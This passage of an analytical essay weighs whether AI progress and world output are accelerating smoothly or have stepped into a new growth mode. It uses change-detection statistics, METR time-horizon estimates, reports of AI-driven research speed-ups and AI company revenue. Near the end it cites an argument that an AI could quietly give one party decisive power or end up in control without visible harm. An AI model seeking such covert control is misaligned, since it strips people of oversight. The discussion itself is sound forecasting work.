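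Even a correct positive result would show only that progress had accelerated. A fixed delay in the feedback loop would rule out a singularity, as we saw earlier, and the waits could stop shrinking for many other reasons.

### A steady decline or a single drop

The test compares acceleration with steady growth, but the step reading predicts a third pattern, in which doubling times drop once and then stay constant. The table compares this pattern with a steady decline in doubling times, ignoring random variation for now. All doubling times are in months.

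| Doubling | Steady decline | Single drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The two series are identical through the second doubling, so even perfect data couldn't tell them apart until after the drop. The original test then starts again, with 4.5 months as the new starting point. If the waits vary at random as before, a reliable decision requires the nine doublings from the second to the tenth. These take more than three years on the path with a single drop, while on the path with a steady decline, the singularity is on average only 1.7 months away by the tenth doubling.

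Real AI data are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that separate straight lines before and after a shift fit best on three of four measures, but several smooth curves also fit well.

Suppose doubling times had been constant for twenty doublings before the drop. That history would be strong evidence against a steady decline at this rate, but we couldn't use it to predict the drop, because a series that will drop next month can have the same past as one that never will. On the step reading, then, we can't get advance warning of a drop from the growth series alone, and have to look for its causes.

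How soon we could notice the drop depends on how many false alarms we accept. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of its usual variation after 500 observations. The change is invisible on a graph, and an optimal method for this kind of problem needs about 500 more observations to detect it.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on spotting when a language model starts making things up, gives the classical limit for such problems:

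shortest average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

The delay is measured in observations. γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the average evidence per observation after the change. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, D is 0.19 per improvement in Li's model. Suppose we accept one false alarm about every 37 years, and that progress before the change is equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. The shortest average delay is then about four and a half years if each improvement is a doubling, 11 months if each is a 10% gain, and six weeks if each is a 1% gain. A tenfold jump in pace takes only about six weeks to detect, even if each improvement is a doubling.

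Accepting more false alarms makes detection faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a method that combines scores from many AI tests usually detects a simulated doubling in pace within two to three months, without being given the date of the change. But it also finds an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contain none, so a detection is a good reason to investigate further but weak evidence on its own. Raising the noise eightfold makes detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration makes little difference.

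For world output, a sudden jump in growth would be quicker to confirm than a gradual acceleration. If growth jumped from 3% to 6% a year, with the same yearly variation of 1.5 percentage points, an observer who accepted one false alarm a century could detect the change in a little over two years. Detecting the hyperbola takes 24 years because its growth rate at first barely differs from 3%.

A step could be gradual, which would give some warning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, up to three years would pass between when growth noticeably departs from its normal fluctuations and when output starts doubling every year. Growth would keep rising during that time, so someone watching only output could easily mistake the start of a step for a very steep hyperbola.

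## Signs to watch in AI and economic data

The two readings describe world output, but each can also be applied to data on AI. AI development's doubling times should keep getting shorter if it follows a single accelerating curve, but should fall once and then stay about the same if it is moving into a new growth mode. The table starts with the measures likely to change first.

| Indicator | On a single curve | In a new growth mode | Late 2026 |
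|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | Doubling time keeps shrinking | Doubling time falls once, then holds steady | Doubles every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the period up to early 2025 |
| Pace of AI research | Keeps rising as AI does more of it | Rises while AI takes over, then levels off | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth rate rises within each company | Total speeds up because the fastest companies become a larger share | Annual rate of eightfold during 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025 |
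| Capital's share of income | Rises gradually | Rises quickly once the new sector is large | Rising slowly in the US |
| World output | Growth rises over decades, unless it first jumps back to the old curve | Growth stays near 3% until the new sector is large enough to affect it | About 3% a year |

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how each system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the system spends working. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

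*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models.

The doubling time has therefore roughly halved, but we need to know whether it is still falling to choose between the readings. Several estimates from the months in between help answer this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives separate figures for 2024 and 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the trend in METR's data as of October.

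| Date of estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | Original | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | Original | 185 days |
| August 2025 | 2025 to August | Original | 135 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days |
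| October 2026 | Since 2023 | Enlarged | 129 days |
| November 2026 | Latest trend | New, harder tasks added | About 110 days |

Greenblatt's two figures look like a continuing acceleration. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly, so a fall from 185 to 135 days in one year would lead to about 85 days in 2026 and to zero in early 2028. The latest figure is 110 days, a smaller fall than that line requires. It is also longer than the 89 days that METR had already found for models since 2024. In METR's own comparison, which covers models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

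The January and October estimates for models since 2023 are easier to compare because they use the same tasks. Adding nine months of new models changed the estimated doubling time only from 131 days to 129. This seems to favour a new constant rate, but only weakly, because the estimate averages over almost four years and so responds slowly. Even if the doubling time had been 85 days throughout those nine months, the estimate would have fallen only to about 118 days, which is within the uncertainty range of 104 to 158 days.

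The enlarged set of tasks was also becoming too easy, and METR warns that it gives unreliable estimates above 16 hours. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When AI can complete nearly every task in a test, further acceleration may not appear in the results.

Overall, the figures look slightly more like a single shift to a faster rate than like a continuing acceleration, but the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence.

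### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

METR's January update made progress look faster without any change in the AI systems. It increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that METR expected to take a person at least eight hours. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the trend became steeper and the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

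Combining results from different sets of tasks can also make progress look slower. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. A year later, the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks. Comparing those two numbers directly gives 2.3 doublings in a year, or one every five months, which is slower than METR's own estimate of one every 3.6 months.

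Equal multiples of the time horizon need not mean equal improvements in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about two minutes to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

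METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. The best models crossed the range where doublings are easier around when the trend seemed to speed up, so part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. But progress beyond 30 minutes is more impressive, because each doubling there represents a larger gain.

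Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

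The tasks also have clear answers that a computer can check, and AI seems to be improving more slowly elsewhere. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that the three measures on which AI progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

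*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. For the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, the forecasts are about 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. This horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of requests were impossible, perhaps because a needed file was missing, the horizon would be close to zero however capable the AI was.

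But a large gap at one date doesn't help us choose between the readings. Both are about how the growth rate changes, and a horizon 33 times shorter could still double just as often. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how fast AI is becoming useful for research.

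### How much of AI research AI can do

Companies can measure how much their researchers use AI, how much work the AI completes, and how much faster research advances as a result. The third is the most relevant to an acceleration and the hardest to measure.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were running more experiments. But OpenAI expected overall progress to increase less than agent use or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

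OpenAI's November follow-up tracks research inputs, such as spending on agents relative to the cost of human labour, separately from outputs, such as code, experiments and better models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives success rates of 79% for checking on training runs but only about 25% for complex coding of the software that runs models. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

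Some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, which would be nearly $6 million over 250 working days. Spending on that scale shows that OpenAI considers the agents valuable, but spending could rise much faster than research output.

Open-ended research is harder to test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and they could have been unusually difficult, but the rejections are evidence that AI was not yet ready to do research without people.

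But AI doesn't have to automate everything to change the pace. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked at confidential data and interviewed staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold increase due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of an increase that large by November at less than 4%.

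This is probably the most direct evidence available of AI speeding up its own development, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### One graph, two interpretations

METR's evidence includes a graph of Anthropic's models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. People have already interpreted this graph in ways that match the two readings.

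In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that METR's findings on public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that view no longer works once the unreleased models on METR's graph are included. With those models, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one.

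dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, draws different lines through the same points. They show a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is a mixture of a sudden step and a faster rate, and dprkay thinks it fits quite well. A larger model would explain the jump, and using that model inside the company would explain some of the faster progress afterwards.

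These interpretations will be hard to tell apart in the near term. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, and a slope 1.63 times as steep would be about 25. Over the next year, the 29-point and 25-point lines would move apart by only about four points, while successive versions of one model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. A continuing acceleration would be easier to see because it would raise the yearly gain well above 29 points.

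The step reading doesn't imply more time to prepare, because a constant new pace could still lead to extreme capabilities quickly. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent rate without any further speed-up and found that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive by the end of 2027. At roughly that point, a company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones.

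The gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index is more direct evidence of whether the pace will continue to rise. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that this gain must have been rising. If it rose above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% and stayed there, we should expect acceleration to continue. A gain that stayed near their recent estimate of 9% would suggest a limited speed-up.

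Epoch AI has also listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months could show whether companies are gradually automating the remaining tasks or whether a few difficult ones are holding back the rest.

### A small sector that grows very fast

If the world economy is about to enter a new growth mode, that mode may already exist on a small scale. Hanson suggests looking for something already growing at about the rate the whole economy will reach later.

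Hanson's example is science before the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling only about once a century. An observer in 1850 would have seen journals increase a hundredfold while output perhaps doubled. World output later also began doubling about every 15 years. The number of US engineers doubled every ten years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson thinks the rough match between these rates weakly suggests that the industrial mode was based on a new way of spreading knowledge.

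Hanson chose these examples in hindsight. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because its power doubled every year or two for decades while world economic growth stayed far below that rate. Falling prices kept spending on computers a small share of the economy, so growth in computing power added much less to output. Spending is therefore a better measure for detecting a new growth mode in AI than computing power or benchmark scores.

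Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold during 2026. Combined revenue can appear to grow faster than exponentially even when each company's growth rate is constant. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of it, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

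If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, total growth of 4.7-fold in 2025 means that Anthropic had about 18% of the two companies' combined revenue at the start of that year and 39% at the end. At the same rates, the total would grow about sixfold in 2026. Anthropic's growing share therefore explains roughly 40% of the rise from 4.7-fold to eightfold. The rest must come from faster growth within the companies, or from a few unusually good months.

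OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. Together that is about $34 billion, or 0.03% of a world economy worth roughly $117 trillion.

If AI companies' revenue keeps growing eightfold a year, it will double every four months and reach about 0.5% of world output by mid-2027. It would then be adding about one percentage point to annual world growth. The true contribution would be smaller, because customers would often be replacing other spending and AI companies buy much of what they need from other firms. In early 2030 their revenue would equal all of current world output, so growth at this rate has to end within about four years unless AI makes the rest of the economy far larger.

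Hanson points out that almost all fast-growing sectors slow down long before they make up a large share of the economy. If AI revenue growth fell from eightfold to 1.5-fold a year while AI was still well below 1% of the economy, AI would look like an ordinary successful industry. If revenue kept growing severalfold a year after AI companies passed a few percent of world output, that would be much stronger evidence of a new growth mode. So far, AI is too small for its growth to show whether it is an ordinary industry or a new growth mode.

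In the earlier example where a new sector can fully replace the old economy, a sector that doubles in less than about seven months produces a fast takeoff under the four-year test. OpenAI's revenue doubled about every seven months between 2023 and 2025, right at the boundary. Anthropic's doubled about every 3.6 months, well below it. But both companies started very small, and there is little reason to expect either rate to continue until AI is a tenth of the economy.

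None of these figures is close to Hanson's projected doubling time of one to two weeks, although a sector growing that fast might still be too small to notice.

### The whole economy

World growth remains ordinary. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund put it at 3.3% for 2024 and 3.2% for 2025, and forecast 3.1% for 2026. Its 2026 forecast for the US was 2.1%. The economy has not returned to Roodman's hyperbola, which would now require growth of more than 7%. But growth of about 3% is consistent with both a slow acceleration from today's rate and a new growth mode that is still too small to notice.

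The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers can increasingly replace workers, falling computer prices should change the structure of the economy before growth becomes explosive. For example, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, information technology should become a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity growth should accelerate.

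Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. But productivity growth wasn't accelerating, and capital wasn't growing rapidly relative to output. Even the trends consistent with a singularity were so slow that one was probably many decades away. His data ended before today's AI systems, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about AI.

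Of the signs to watch, capital's share of income has changed the most in recent data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of business income at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, down from around 63% in 2000 and the lowest since its records began in 1947. At that average pace, workers' share would take well over a century to reach zero, and most of the fall came before firms used much AI. A drop of several points within two or three years would be a more convincing sign.

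Productivity data are less clear. Furman found only small and debatable signs of an effect from AI, and new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because firms spend time reorganizing their work before that effort adds to output. Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence against a coming acceleration, and a single strong year could just as easily come from the business cycle.

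Nordhaus's tests are all about whether machines can replace workers. Both a smooth and an abrupt AI-driven acceleration in growth require that, so even a clear pass on every test wouldn't show which one was coming.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives a more basic reason not to rely on output, which is that people could lose their ability to influence how AI turns out before growth changes. An AI system that is very good at persuasion, hacking or AI research could give someone decisive power while adding little to sales. Systems that would add much more to sales, such as house-building robots, might take longer to develop and to gain approval.

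Kokotajlo also argues that a slow takeoff might not bring small accidents that serve as warnings, a public that understands the risks, or many competing AI systems of similar strength, though people often assume it would. Output could double over four years without any of these, for example if one company's AI did most of the new work and caused no visible harm until it was in control.

Economic output is still worth watching, because governments measure it regularly and AI companies can't easily exaggerate their effect on the whole economy. If Christiano is right that weaker but valuable systems would come first, rapid growth clearly caused by AI would be an important warning, but ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence that no acceleration is coming.

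### Observations that would favour one reading

Over the next few years, the most useful comparison would be between successive time horizons on the same tasks. Four or five consecutive doublings that each took less time than the last would favour the single curve. A doubling time that stayed at 3.6 months would favour a new growth mode, but if we need nine doublings to be sure, as in the earlier statistical test, we would have to wait until the middle of 2029. By then the horizon would have grown from 27 hours to almost 14,000, or about seven years of full-time human work.

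We should look at revenue separately for each company or product. If companies keep growing at steady but different rates, and the total speeds up only because the faster-growing ones make up more of it, that fits the step reading. If growth rates rose in most companies at once, that would fit the single curve better, especially if the same thing were happening outside AI.

World output could provide clearer evidence later. Even with a feedback exponent B of 1, a smooth hyperbola that starts at 3% growth takes 23 years to reach 10%, so an AI-driven rise from 3% to 10% within five years would be strong evidence against a smooth acceleration from today's rate. We would need later data to tell whether growth had jumped back to the old hyperbola or entered a new growth mode. On the hyperbola, growth would keep rising, while in a new mode it would settle at a roughly constant rate once AI-run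 industries made up most of the economy.

Many of the signs that people find most striking would be evidence for an AI-driven acceleration, but not for how abrupt it would be. These include rapid growth in AI revenue, faster AI research than in 2024, a rising share of income for capital, and even a first year of 10% world economic growth.

Other results would count against both readings as forecasts for AI. AI might take over nearly all the work at leading companies without speeding up research for several years, or AI revenue growth might fall to a few percent a year while the industry was still less than 1% of the economy. In either case, we should expect AI to have a much more ordinary effect on growth, whichever reading better describes the past.
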